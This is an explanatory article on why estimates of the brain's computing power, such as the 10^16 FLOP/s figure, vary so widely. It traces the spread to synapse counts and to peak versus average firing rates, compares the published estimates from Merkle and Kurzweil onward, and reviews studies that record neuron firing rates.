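# How Neuron Firing Rates Shape Estimates of the Brain's Computing Power, and Why 10^16 FLOP/s Is Disputed

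## Neurons, spikes, synapses and FLOP/s

Estimates of the human brain's computing power state how many arithmetic operations per second a computer would need to perform to match a brain. Most multiply the number of synapses, the connections between the brain's cells, by how often a signal arrives at each one. The brain has at least 10^14 (a hundred trillion) synapses. At 200 signals a second, near the maximum firing rate used in such estimates, that gives 2×10^16 operations a second, and several well-known figures of about 10^16 come from calculations of this kind. At one signal a second, much closer to the average, the same calculation gives 10^14.

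Carlsmith's (2020) survey for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, puts the V100, a data-centre chip that then cost about $10,000, at 10^14 operations a second. The lower answer is therefore equivalent to one such chip and the higher answer to two hundred, a difference due entirely to the firing rate.

### How a neuron fires

A neuron is a cell with a main body, branching dendrites that receive signals from other cells, and a long thin axon that carries signals away. The axon splits at its far end, and each branch stops just short of another cell. The junction between the two cells, including the narrow gap, is called a synapse.

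Pumps in the neuron's membrane keep the concentrations of ions (charged atoms) unequal inside and outside the cell, which produces a resting voltage of about −70 millivolts across the membrane. Each signal that arrives at a synapse raises or lowers this voltage slightly. These changes add together and then fade, so inputs that arrive at the same time have more effect than the same inputs spread out over time. If the voltage climbs to a threshold, around −55 millivolts, channels in the membrane open, ions rush in, and the voltage jumps for about a millisecond. This jump is called a spike, or action potential. In the textbook account, spikes are all-or-nothing, meaning that a stronger input may cause more spikes but not bigger ones. Carlsmith lists exceptions, such as spikes whose shape varies enough to alter what happens at the synapse, but the usual estimates ignore them.

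The spike travels down the axon to its terminals, where it lets in calcium that can trigger the release of neurotransmitter, a chemical that crosses the gap and binds to receptors on the next cell. The receptors directly or indirectly open ion channels, which shifts the receiving cell's voltage. Modellers summarise the expected size and direction of that shift in one number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with the history of activity on both sides of the synapse, and these changes are a large part of what neuroscientists mean by learning.

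The average probability that a spike releases any neurotransmitter at a single release site ranges from below 0.1 to above 0.9, so many spikes reach a synapse but have no effect on the receiving cell. Estimates of the brain's computing power count these spikes anyway. Nearly all the calculations below are in synaptic events, where one event is one spike arriving at one synapse.

A spike travels along every branch of the neuron's axon, so it produces about as many synaptic events as the axon has synapses, often thousands. Neurons also influence each other through direct electrical junctions and slowly diffusing chemicals, which a simple count of synaptic events leaves out.

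### How many neurons, how many synapses

Before 2009, the usual figure for the number of neurons in the human brain was 100 billion, which had no clear study behind it, according to Goriely's *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024). In 2009, Suzana Herculano-Houzel's group published a count of 86 billion. The group used the isotropic fractionator, a technique that breaks tissue down into a suspension of cell nuclei. Researchers stain the nuclei, count them in small samples and calculate the total from those counts. *The Search for True Numbers of Neurons and Glial Cells* (von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel, 2016) describes the method as validated.

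Goriely, a mathematician, objects to the conclusions people have drawn from the count. It came from four male brains, with a mean of 86.1 billion neurons and a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is therefore 86.1 ± 3.182 × 8.1/√4, or about 73 to 99 billion. Roberto Lent's group later applied the same technique to the brains of five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, with an interval of roughly 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has explained the gap. Lent, who worked on both counts, defends the 86 billion figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025), where he stresses how hard post-mortem work on human brains is. That is a fair answer to the complaint about small samples, but the estimate is still just as uncertain.

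The disagreement over the number of neurons hardly affects estimates of computing power, because the highest count, 99 billion, is only 1.6 times the lowest, 61 billion, while the two firing rates differ by a factor of 200. The neurons' location matters more. According to BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements, about 69 billion of the 86 billion are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain with only a tenth of its mass. Most of these are granule cells, which receive only a few synapses each.

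Synapses are harder to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) estimates an average of 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex, the folded outer sheet that makes up most of the brain's volume, with a spread between brains of about 17%. The researchers sampled the brains of five young men, measuring the density of synapses in small blocks of tissue and multiplying it by the volume of each region. BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cortex* gives 150 trillion, from a 2003 paper. Another BioNumbers entry gives 360 trillion, based on 29,800 synapses per neuron, but has a note saying that the paper cited for the 29,800 does not contain it.

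Estimates of the total number of synapses in the brain involve a guess about those outside the neocortex. *Scale of the Human Brain*, a page from AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, starts from 20 billion neocortical neurons with 7,000 synapses each, or 1.4×10^14 synapses. The neocortex has about 80% of the brain's volume and uses about 44% of its energy. If synapses are distributed in proportion to volume, the whole brain has about 1.3 times as many as the neocortex; if in proportion to energy use, about 2.3 times as many. This gives 1.8 to 3.2×10^14 synapses. The page also notes that people often multiply 7,000 by all 100 billion neurons to get 7×10^14, which is a mistake because the 7,000 applies only to the neocortex.

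Most of the literature gives a wider range of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, based on 10^11 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. The counts favour the lower part of this range. An average of 10,000 looks high when most neurons are granule cells, but 10^15 is difficult to exclude without convincing counts outside the cortex.

### From synaptic events to FLOP/s

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in something like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these a machine performs each second. Nothing in the brain works this way, but estimates of its computing power require only that enough FLOPs could reproduce the results of its processing.

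The basic formula is:

**FLOP/s = synapses × firing rate × FLOPs per synaptic event**

With 10^14 synapses, one spike a second and one FLOP per event, it gives 10^14 FLOP/s. Each factor carries an assumption.

Basing an estimate on the number of synapses means assuming that the computing happens at the synapses and that they are interchangeable. It also leaves out the work of checking whether each neuron has reached its firing threshold. A program that checks every neuron a thousand times a second may use as much computation on the checks as on the synapses, even though there are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses.

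The firing rate is used to approximate how many spikes reach an average synapse each second. Multiplying by it assumes that a synapse requires no FLOPs when no spike arrives, which Carlsmith calls the "sparse FLOPs assumption". Some simulations don't meet this assumption because they update every synapse at every time step, so their FLOP/s are calculated using the number of time steps per second instead of the firing rate.

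The exact number of synaptic events per second is Σ rᵢkᵢ, where rᵢ is the firing rate of neuron i and kᵢ is the number of synapses its axon makes. Multiplying the total number of synapses by the average firing rate gives the same result only if firing rate is uncorrelated with the number of synapses a neuron makes. As an invented example, suppose 80% of neurons are silent and make only 10% of the synapses, while the others all fire at the same rate. The average over neurons is then 0.2 of that rate, but the average over synapses is 0.9 of it, so the formula gives an estimate 4.5 times too low. Some mismatch is likely in the brain, because so many of its neurons are in the cerebellum and so many of its synapses are in the neocortex. But only an extreme imbalance could raise the average over synapses to 200 spikes a second if the average over neurons were one.

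The usual minimum is one FLOP per synaptic event, which adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. This assumes that the weight captures everything that matters about the event, including the effects of chance and timing, and that learning either takes little computation or is counted separately. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs per event.

### Memory and data movement

A computer can have enough FLOP/s to run the model but too little memory to store its weights. At one byte per synapse, the weights take up 10^14 to 10^15 bytes. A V100 holds about 3×10^10 bytes, so Carlsmith estimates that storage alone would require roughly 3,000 to 30,000 chips, even though a single chip could handle the arithmetic for 10^14 synapses at one spike a second. Lowering the firing rate reduces the arithmetic but not the storage.

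The chip also has to move the weights from memory to the circuits that add them. If each synaptic event means fetching one byte, 10^14 events a second means moving 10^14 bytes a second, about a hundred times what a V100 can read from its own memory. Storing the weights can also be a problem. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich's brain simulation would have needed 10,000 terabytes for its synaptic weights. He did not have that much memory, so the program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step, which took extra computation.

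Carlsmith assumes that memory and bandwidth are adequate. That is reasonable for isolating one quantity, but it means a FLOP/s figure alone is not enough to determine which actual machine would suffice.

### Three meanings of "brain-equivalent"

People use phrases like "brain-equivalent compute" for at least three quantities: the computation needed to simulate a brain, an amount that would be enough to do what a brain does, and the minimum needed to do it.

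Carlsmith uses an analogy to distinguish them. Someone wants to build a brick bridge over a river and wonders whether they have enough bricks, but the only example they can study is an old bridge nearby. If the old bridge is brick, they can count its bricks and may learn that 100,000 are enough, but not whether a cleverer design would need half as many. If it is steel, they can still work out how many bricks would do the same job, but they can't say how many bricks are "equivalent" to it until they specify what the two bridges must have in common.

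The computing resources needed to simulate a brain depend heavily on the level of detail chosen and on how the program is written. For example, a program can update synapses at every time step or only when a spike arrives. Measurements of the resources used by brain simulations on supercomputers reflect these choices.

Doing what a brain does is a looser requirement, because the computer only has to produce suitable outputs for the same inputs, by any method. Applying the synapse formula here requires an extra assumption, that a model which reproduces the signals each cell sends to other cells also reproduces the cell's contribution to the task, whatever else it leaves out. The question is then how many FLOPs per synaptic event are sufficient. Estimates that scale up from a program able to do the job of one part of the brain, such as the retina, also concern what is sufficient. AI forecasters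 mostly need to know this too, but they must add the much larger amount of computation used to train a system, and having the hardware does not provide the software.

The minimum FLOP/s needed for the brain's tasks could be far lower. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes a great many spikes, but a computer does it in one FLOP. Arithmetic is an unfair test because the brain did not evolve for it. Paul Christiano, an adviser on Carlsmith's project, expected the brain's methods to be close to the most efficient possible for at least some tasks, but Carlsmith did not investigate that claim. Unless that claim is true, a FLOP/s figure high enough for the brain's tasks is only an upper bound on the minimum.

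Researchers can determine the firing rate from recordings and the brain's energy supply without taking a view on how brain activity equates to FLOP/s. Whether they should use the rate, and what they should multiply it by, depends on which of these quantities they want to estimate.

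## Where the 10^16 figure and its rivals come from

Estimates of about 10^16 operations a second for the human brain have been in print since at least 1989. Most come from putting round numbers into the synapse formula, and those numbers vary a good deal between writers.

### Two routes to the same number

In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), the computer scientist Ralph Merkle multiplied roughly 10^15 synapses by about 10 impulses a second at each to get 10^16 "synapse operations" a second. He chose that unit because he thought neither the mip (a million instructions per second) nor the megaflop suited a brain. His total is therefore a figure in FLOP/s only if one synapse operation counts as one FLOP. He described the 10 as the average firing rate and cited a 1985 neuroscience textbook for it.

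Three years later the inventor Ray Kurzweil reached nearly the same total from quite different inputs. In his magazine column *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* (1992), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each, which makes 10^14 connections, and then by 200 computations a second per connection, to get 2×10^16 computations a second. He used the same calculation in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and the total also appears, as "20 million billion", in Edge's *The Singularity*. In the 1992 column, Kurzweil cited no source for the 200 and did not call it a firing rate. He used it as the speed at which a connection can work, and assumed that all 10^14 connections work at that speed all the time.

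Merkle therefore assumed ten times as many synapses as Kurzweil, and Kurzweil assumed a rate twenty times Merkle's, so the two differences nearly cancel. Merkle's count is three to six times higher than the 1.8 to 3.2×10^14 synapses that AI Impacts worked out for the whole brain, and Kurzweil's is two to three times lower. If both had used 2×10^14, Merkle would have got 2×10^15 and Kurzweil 4×10^16. Their agreement on 10^16 is a coincidence, so neither estimate supports the other.

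### The estimates factor by factor

Carver Mead, an engineer who designed analogue chips modelled on nervous tissue, gave another well-known version in *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990). He put the brain at 10^16 synapses, each receiving about ten pulses a second on average, and the total at 10^16 complex operations a second, although those factors multiply to 10^17. Mead was writing "in rough numbers", and one exponent may be a slip, since with 10^15 synapses his calculation would match Merkle's.

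In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, an average of 100 signals a second, and 5 bits per signal. He rounded the product, 2.5×10^17, to 10^17. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark multiplied 10^11 neurons by 10^4 connections each and one firing a second to get 10^15 FLOP/s. He warned that the exact timing of spikes and the inner workings of neurons might raise the requirement.

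*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) gives two more estimates that multiply factors in this way, and AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* gives one that counts messages instead of arithmetic operations. The last column of the table recalculates each estimate using a rate of one event per second and keeps the other factors the same.

| Estimate | Synapses | Events per synapse per second | Operations per event | Published total | Kind of rate | Total at 1 event a second |
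|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 1 | 10^16 | supposed average | 10^15 |
| Mead, 1990 | 10^16 | 10 | 1 | 10^16 (factors give 10^17) | supposed average | 10^16 |
| Kurzweil, 1992 and 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 | 2×10^16 | peak | 10^14 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5×10^14 | 100 | 5 | 10^17 (factors give 2.5×10^17) | supposed average, as high as a peak | 2.5×10^15 |
| Kurzweil, 2005, synaptic transactions | 10^14 | 200 | 1 | about 10^16 | peak | 10^14 |
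| Kurzweil, 2005, full detail | 10^14 | 100 to 200 | 1,000 | 10^19 | peak | 10^17 |
| AI Impacts, 2015 | 1.8 to 3.2×10^14 | 0.1 to 2 | 1 | 0.18 to 6.4×10^14 | average | 1.8 to 3.2×10^14 |
| Tegmark, 2017 | 10^15 | 1 | 1 | 10^15 | average | 10^15 |

At one event a second, Kurzweil's early figure falls by a factor of 200 and Merkle's by only 10, so the two no longer agree. Bostrom's falls by a factor of 100, and Tegmark's doesn't change. Mead's has to be recalculated from its factors, which give 10^16 at that rate, the same total he printed. Dividing his printed total by ten would wrongly give 10^15.

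Using one event a second in every calculation lowers the estimates but doesn't bring them much closer together. Excluding AI Impacts' range and the 10^19 row, which assumes a thousand operations per event, the estimates range from 10^15 to 2.5×10^17 with the published rates, a factor of 250. At one event a second they range from 10^14 to 10^16, a factor of 100. Nearly all of the remaining spread comes from different synapse numbers, and it disappears if every row uses the counted 1.8 to 3.2×10^14 synapses. Each calculation with one operation per event then gives about 2 to 3×10^14, and Bostrom's gives five times that because he multiplies by 5 bits per event.

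The table also shows that the label "average" is an unreliable guide to what a firing rate represents. Bostrom called 100 signals a second an average, but 100 is the bottom of the range that brain estimates usually quote for a neuron's maximum. Merkle's and Mead's figure of 10 a second is too low for a maximum, yet it is five times the top of AI Impacts' range for the average. Someone checking an old estimate has to examine the number itself and the evidence behind it.

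### What Kurzweil's 2005 figure rests on

Kurzweil arrives at about 10^16 twice in the same chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, using different arguments for different purposes, so the figure is only partly a peak-rate estimate.

The first argument scales up from programs that do the job of one part of the brain. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, worked from the retina and got 10^14 calculations a second for the whole brain. The engineer Lloyd Watts wrote software that locates a sound from the delay between its arrival at two sensors, and he estimated that matching human performance takes 10^11 calculations a second. The auditory regions responsible contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so Kurzweil multiplies by 1,000 and again gets 10^14. A University of Texas simulation of 10^4 neurons from the cerebellum needed about 10^8 calculations a second, which is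 10^4 per neuron, or 10^15 for the brain's 10^11 neurons.

Kurzweil's estimates range from 10^14 to 10^15, but he adopts 10^16 as "more conservative". "Conservative" here means higher, because he was predicting when computers would match brains, and it was more cautious to overestimate the hardware needed than to underestimate it. He doesn't use a whole-brain firing rate to reach this figure.

The second argument is about "uploading", or copying a particular person's knowledge and personality into a computer. Kurzweil thinks this might require simulating individual neurons and their parts. He multiplies 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each to get 10^14 connections, and assumes that each connection takes five milliseconds to reset, so it can act at most 200 times a second. That gives 2×10^16 transactions a second, which he rounds to 10^16. He then allows 1,000 calculations per transaction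 for the complicated ways in which inputs interact inside a neuron, and arrives at 10^19, which he calls an upper bound. The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, repeats the multiplication with 100 transactions a second per connection instead of 200, and gives the resulting 10^16 as the requirement for functional simulation.

Replacing the peak rate with one event a second therefore lowers the figures in the second argument, with the transactions dropping to 10^14 and the upper bound to 10^17. The functional estimates in the first argument stay at 10^14 to 10^15. Strictly speaking, the headline 10^16 stays as well, because Kurzweil did not derive it from the synapses. But he gives no reason for choosing a safety margin of ten to a hundred, and that margin happens to bring his estimate back to roughly the total he had been publishing since 1992.

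Kurzweil's functional estimates are also less solid than their agreement suggests. If the auditory regions hold at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, the multiplier for scaling up to the whole brain is at most 1,000, which makes 10^14 an upper limit. The cerebellum estimate depends on whether one scales by neurons or by synapses. Elsewhere in the book, Kurzweil describes the Texas model as having 300,000 synapses, or about 30 per simulated neuron, while he takes 1,000 to be typical of real neurons. The model used roughly 330 calculations per second per synapse, so scaling it to 10^14 synapses gives 3×10^16 calculations per second, about thirty times the result of scaling by neurons.

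### Scaling up from the retina

Such estimates often use the retina because engineers can say fairly exactly what it does. It detects edges and movement, and robots need programs that do the same.

Moravec's version, as Kurzweil reports it, begins with about a million small regions of the image, in which the retina makes ten million detections of edges or motion every second. That is ten a second for each region. From decades of building robot vision systems, Moravec judged that a computer needs about 100 instructions to reproduce one detection as well as the retina does it. The image-processing layer of the retina contains about 0.02 grams of neurons, and the brain is about 75,000 times heavier. The arithmetic is:

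- retina: 10^7 detections a second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions a second
- brain: 10^9 × 75,000 = 7.5×10^13, or about 10^14 instructions a second

Merkle worked from the optic nerve instead. Each of its million or so axons carries the output of one ganglion cell, a neuron that typically compares the light at the centre of a small patch of the image with the light around it. Merkle assumed that one such comparison takes about 100 analogue additions and that the cell makes it about 100 times a second. For both assumptions he cites a private communication from Tom Binford. To get from retina to brain he compared numbers of cells, with 10^8 in the retina and somewhere between 10^10 and 10^12 in the brain:

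- retina: 100 additions × 100 a second × 10^6 axons = 10^10 additions a second
- brain: 10^10 × (100 to 10,000) = 10^12 to 10^14 additions a second

Moravec's and Merkle's calculations both include the rate at which the retina has to refresh its description of the scene, which is ten times a second in Moravec's and a hundred in Merkle's. Neither uses the average firing rate of neurons in the brain, so setting that average at 0.1 spikes a second would not change either figure.

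Merkle's retina does ten times as much work as Moravec's, and yet his brain does no more. The reason is the scaling. With the modern count of 86 billion neurons, Merkle's ratio becomes 860, against Moravec's 75,000 by weight. The four possible combinations are easy to work out:

| | Scaled by number of neurons (×860) | Scaled by weight (×75,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's retina, 10^9 a second | 8.6×10^11 | 7.5×10^13 |
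| Merkle's retina, 10^10 a second | 8.6×10^12 | 7.5×10^14 |

Scaling up from the retina by cell count instead of by weight changes the result by a factor of 87, nearly as much as changing the assumed firing rate from one spike a second to a hundred. Neither method is clearly right. Counting cells treats a granule cell in the cerebellum, which has only a handful of synapses, the same as a cortical neuron with thousands. Weighing tissue includes long-distance wiring and supporting cells, which may need much less computation per gram than the retina's densely packed circuits. Both methods also assume that the rest of the brain works about as efficiently as the retina, whose task is unusually fixed and repetitive. Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* gave a figure of about 10^13, a tenth of his later one.

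Merkle noticed that his retina-based range was at least a hundred times lower than his synapse-based estimate of 10^16. He suggested that an analogue addition is a higher-level operation than a synapse operation, so it was "perhaps not surprising" that the brain performs fewer of them. That explanation is doubtful if a synaptic event counts as at least one addition, the usual minimum. A lower firing rate is a simpler explanation for part of the gap. At one event per synapse per second, his synapse figure becomes 10^15, and with a modern synapse count it becomes 2 to 3×10^14, only a little above the top of his retina range. This gives only weak support for using the average rate, because the retina figures change so much with the scaling. Merkle's third calculation, from the brain's energy supply, gave an upper limit of about 2×10^15. He concluded that the brain performs between 10^13 and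 10^16 operations a second.

### Counting messages instead of arithmetic

*A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 7 May 2015) announced an estimate from AI Impacts in traversed edges per second (TEPS). This unit comes from a supercomputer benchmark called Graph 500, which generates a large random network of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). The program starts at one node, visits all its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on until it has reached every node it can. The score is the number of edges it follows per second, so a machine with fast arithmetic but slow internal communication scores badly.

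AI Impacts treats the brain as a network of the same kind, in which neurons are the points, synapses are the links, and each spike arriving at a synapse follows one link. The brain's score is then the number of synaptic events per second:

**1.8 to 3.2×10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes a second = 0.18 to 6.4×10^14 TEPS**

This is the synapse formula without its last factor, so it doesn't require deciding how many FLOPs to assign to each spike. That helps because researchers can count spikes and synapses but do not know in detail what operations the brain carries out. AI Impacts treats the result as a lower bound on the communication a computer would need to run a simulation that includes neural connections and firing.

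The comparison makes several assumptions of its own. It leaves out communication inside a neuron. It treats following a link as equivalent to sending a spike, although a spike's timing might carry extra information; one of the authors expected this to make less than a twofold difference. It also assumes that the average firing rate across neurons is close to the average across synapses, which AI Impacts says it did not check. Finally, points in the test network have 32 links on average, while neurons have several thousand. AI Impacts expects this difference to matter little, because search time depends mostly on the total number of links.

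The highest score on the benchmark in November 2014 was 2.3×10^13 TEPS, set by Sequoia, a computer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. That was slightly above the bottom of AI Impacts' range for the brain and about one twenty-eighth of the top. The comparison depends heavily on the assumed firing rate. With 200 spikes a second in the formula, the brain would have scored 3.6 to 6.4×10^16 TEPS, at least 1,500 times as much as Sequoia.

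A second AI Impacts page, *Brain performance in FLOPS*, converts this TEPS estimate into FLOP/s. It compares the TEPS and FLOP/s scores of eight supercomputers and finds a ratio of about 1.9 billion traversed edges per trillion FLOPs. If brains had the same ratio, 0.18 to 6.4×10^14 TEPS would correspond to 0.9 to 33.7×10^16 FLOP/s, a range that starts near 10^16.

An estimate with a realistically low average firing rate can still reach 10^16 if it assigns enough arithmetic to each event. The conversion assigns about 530 FLOPs to each synaptic event (a trillion divided by 1.9 billion), where Merkle and Kurzweil counted one operation. The 530 comes from supercomputers, and searching a network takes hardly any floating-point arithmetic, so the ratio mostly reflects how much arithmetic capacity the designers installed alongside the communication links. AI Impacts says it has not investigated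 whether the brain's ratio is similar, and there is no reason to expect it to be. The TEPS range is the better supported of the two results.

### The objection, and how the figures have moved

The complaint that 10^16 relies on the wrong firing rate appears plainly in an exchange between two commenters on the internet forum LessWrong. They were commenting on *MIRI's Approach* (So8res, 2015), a post about how the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, chooses its research problems. jacob_cannell remarked that human intelligence needs about 10 watts and at most around 10^14 "switches" a second, far fewer than a graphics chip. V_V replied that a neuron firing is a more complex event than a logic gate switching, and that people usually put real-time simulation of a brain in the petaflops range, which is 10^15 FLOP/s and up. jacob_cannell called this "a tad too high" and offered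 10^14 instead, based on 10^14 synapses and an average rate of one spike a second.

V_V then traced the disagreement to the choice of firing rate. The people who arrive at 10^16 use a typical neuron's maximum rate, about 100 a second, while Cannell used the average. V_V still saw a case for the higher rate, because a neuron has to do some computing whether or not it fires, and a naive simulation would have to update it a hundred times a second or more. But if the result is nearly always "do not fire", it carries little information, and a cleverer program might take advantage of that. V_V said they had no strong intuition about which consideration matters more.

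V_V's historical account fits Kurzweil's calculation of 1992 and 1999 very well. It does not fit Merkle or Mead, who believed they were using an average and whose totals are high largely because of their synapse counts. It also does not fit the functional argument in Kurzweil's 2005 book. Neither commenter cited any evidence for a rate.

Most later estimates start from the average firing rate. Carlsmith multiplies 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes a second and gets 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events a second. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* quotes that range, describes its upper end as too cautious, and narrows it to 10^13 to 10^14.

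Kurzweil has also lowered his estimate, to about 10^14 calculations a second in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, a hundredth of his 2005 figure. The firing rate is one of his reasons. He now writes that neurons fire about once a second, while 200 times a second is close to their theoretical maximum, and he cites an even lower AI Impacts estimate of the rate, based on the brain's energy use.

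Kurzweil's recollections of his earlier estimates are less consistent. In a passage from his 2024 book, quoted in Live Forever Club's *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he says he argued in a 1993 debate with his mentor, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that about 10^14 calculations a second were needed "to begin to emulate human intelligence". On the radio programme Science Friday, he remembered his estimate as "about a trillion", or 10^12. But in a column published in November 1992, shortly before the debate, he gave a figure of 2×10^16. The 10^14 figure may be lower because beginning to emulate a mind takes less computation than matching a brain.

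## How often neurons fire, measured by recording

No instrument can record every neuron in a brain at once, so peak and average firing rates both come from samples. Researchers find the peak rate by stimulating single cells as strongly as they can and counting the spikes. Finding the average rate requires a sample in which quiet cells are as likely to appear as active ones, which is much harder to get.

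### The fastest a neuron can fire

The sodium channels that open to produce a spike then inactivate and must recover before they can open again. For 1 to 2 milliseconds, the absolute refractory period, no input can trigger another spike. During the relative refractory period, about 3 to 4 milliseconds, only an unusually strong input can. From these times, AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* (2015) estimates that the limit for most neurons should lie between 250 spikes a second (one every 4 milliseconds) and 1,000 (one every millisecond).

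That limit concerns the gap between one spike and the next, and a cell may not be able to sustain that pace. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016), in *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*, measured how fast some of the quickest cells can fire for half a second. They recorded from fast-spiking neurons, which inhibit the cells around them, in slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from 24 patients, most of them with epilepsy. They injected current in half-second steps, each stronger than the last, until the spikes became too small to count as full spikes. The maximum rate averaged 338 spikes a second across the 92 human cells and ranged from 191 to 641 in individual cells. Monkey cells averaged 450, and mouse cells averaged 215 or 415 depending on the region of cortex.

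The peak of 100 to 200 spikes a second that brain estimates usually assume is therefore too low for fast-spiking cells, but these are perhaps only 7 or 8% of cortical neurons. They make up a third to 40% of the cortex's inhibitory neurons, which by the usual textbook figure are about a fifth of the total. Most of the others are pyramidal cells, which excite their targets and normally can't sustain even 100 spikes a second. *High-frequency, high-intensity electrical stimulation selectively activates human fast-spiking interneurons* reports that in slices of human cortex, pyramidal cells in the upper layers responded reliably to 20 electrical pulses a second, but fired at only about the same rate when given 50 or 100. The fast-spiking cells kept pace. A drug that blocks inhibition let the pyramidal cells fire somewhat faster but did not remove the effect.

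Fast-spiking cells rarely fire at their maximum rate in a living brain either. Wang and colleagues also recorded 18 probable fast-spiking cells in a monkey that was holding its gaze on a target. Only 5% of the gaps between spikes were short enough for a rate above about 363 spikes a second. Short gaps take up little time, so the cells spent much less than 5% of the session firing that fast. The shortest gap in any of the recordings was 0.6 milliseconds, equivalent to 1,717 spikes a second. That is shorter than the textbook absolute refractory period, so the electrode may have mixed up spikes from two cells.

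A neuron's peak firing rate is a poor guide to its average, because cells with low averages can also fire quickly for a moment. In *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008) measured the shortest gap between spikes in each of 145 neurons in awake rats. The median was 4 milliseconds, equivalent to 250 spikes a second, although the median firing rate without any sound playing was only 2.8 spikes a second.

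Some popular estimates treat the two as ends of one range. In NeuWrite West's *What is the synaptic firing rate of the human brain?*, the neuroscientist Astra Bryant puts a typical neuron at anywhere from under 1 to about 200 spikes a second and multiplies both ends by 100 trillion synapses. This gives 10^14 to 2×10^16 synaptic events a second, the same two figures as in the opening example of brain estimates. Bryant calls such calculations "absolutely meaningless" because firing depends so much on what the brain is doing. The upper figure is also unrealistic because it requires every neuron to fire at its peak rate at the same time.

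### Looking for the quiet cells

For decades, experimenters measured firing by pushing a thin metal electrode slowly through the cortex until they found a cell spiking vigorously. Levenstein and Okun (2022), in *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking*, point out that hundreds of neurons lie within about 50 micrometres of the tip, close enough to detect. That experimenters still had to search for an active cell implies that most of these neurons were not active.

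Other studies selected active cells on purpose. Baddeley, Abbott and colleagues (1997), in *Responses of neurons in primary and inferior temporal visual cortices*, showed videos of natural scenes to three anaesthetised cats and two awake macaques and used only cells that responded to visual stimuli. The cat cells, in the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, averaged 4.0 spikes a second. The macaque cells, in a later visual area on the side of the brain, averaged 18 during the video and 14 when the screen was blank. The two sets differ in species, brain area and anaesthesia, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of them. Anaesthesia probably accounts for some of it, since an earlier study of unanaesthetised cats found 8.9 spikes a second.

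AI Impacts divides figures like these by about ten, turning a range of 3 to 18 into 0.3 to 1.8, because of a supposedly conservative estimate that at least 90% of neurons are silent. The estimate comes from comparing the number of neurons an electrode should detect, given its range and how densely neurons are packed, with the much smaller number it does detect. "Silent" here means too quiet to notice, so these neurons may still fire. The electrode may also miss some cells because it damaged them or because the body of the probe blocked their signals.

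Testing the 90% figure requires a method that finds neurons without relying on their spikes. One such method is cell-attached recording, in which the experimenter presses a glass pipette against a neuron's membrane to detect its spikes. Neurons that never fire are still counted. The method may be biased towards cells that are easy to attach to, and it is slow because it records one neuron at a time.

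O'Connor, Peron and colleagues (2010), in *Neural Activity in Barrel Cortex Underlying Vibrissa-Based Object Localization in Mice*, recorded 106 neurons this way while mice used their whiskers to judge the position of a pole. Only 14 of the cells (13%) were silent, meaning they fired less than about once every two minutes. The average rate was 7.35 spikes a second across all 106 cells and 8.47 without the silent ones. Missing every silent cell would therefore have made the average 15% too high, which is far less than a factor of ten.

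The busiest tenth of the neurons fired about half of all the spikes, so a researcher who found only those neurons would have got an average about five times too high. Even that error wouldn't justify dividing the average by ten. Levenstein and Okun conclude from this and similar evidence that the supposedly large number of silent neurons is "a non-problem", because most of the undetected cells do fire, but slowly. They estimate that in a column of mouse sensory cortex about 15% of neurons are silent, another 25% fire less than once a second, and 25% fire more than ten times a second.

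The correction is smaller still for silicon probes, which have largely replaced single electrodes. Experimenters insert these probes without searching for active cells, but software has to assign each spike to a neuron by the spike's shape, which takes a fair number of spikes per neuron. According to Levenstein and Okun, the probes should pick up about twice as many neurons as the software isolates. The missing half probably contribute to a background of unassigned spikes, typically 20 to 50% as many as come from the isolated neurons. If so, the average rate over all the neurons is 0.6 to 0.75 times the average over the isolated ones, and uncorrected probe data are too high by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7.

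Some brain regions come much closer to the 90% figure. *Sparse activity of identified dentate granule cells during spatial exploration* reports contact recordings from the dentate gyrus, part of the brain's memory system, in rats exploring an arena. Of the 190 recordings, 163 (86%) were from silent neurons. Such cells spiked when injected with current, so they were able to fire. A single correction for silent neurons can't be right for both this region and the sensory cortex.

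Kerr, Greenberg and Helmchen (2005) reported the lowest well-known firing rate for the cortex in *Imaging input and output of neocortical networks in vivo*. They filled rat cortex with a dye that brightens when a spike lets calcium into a cell, which allowed them to observe a whole local population, including quiet cells. Neurons fired less than 0.1 times a second. In deep sleep and under anaesthesia, cortical networks alternate between near-silence and periods of activity called "Up states". Only about 10% of the neurons were active in any one Up state, and a different 10% were active each time.

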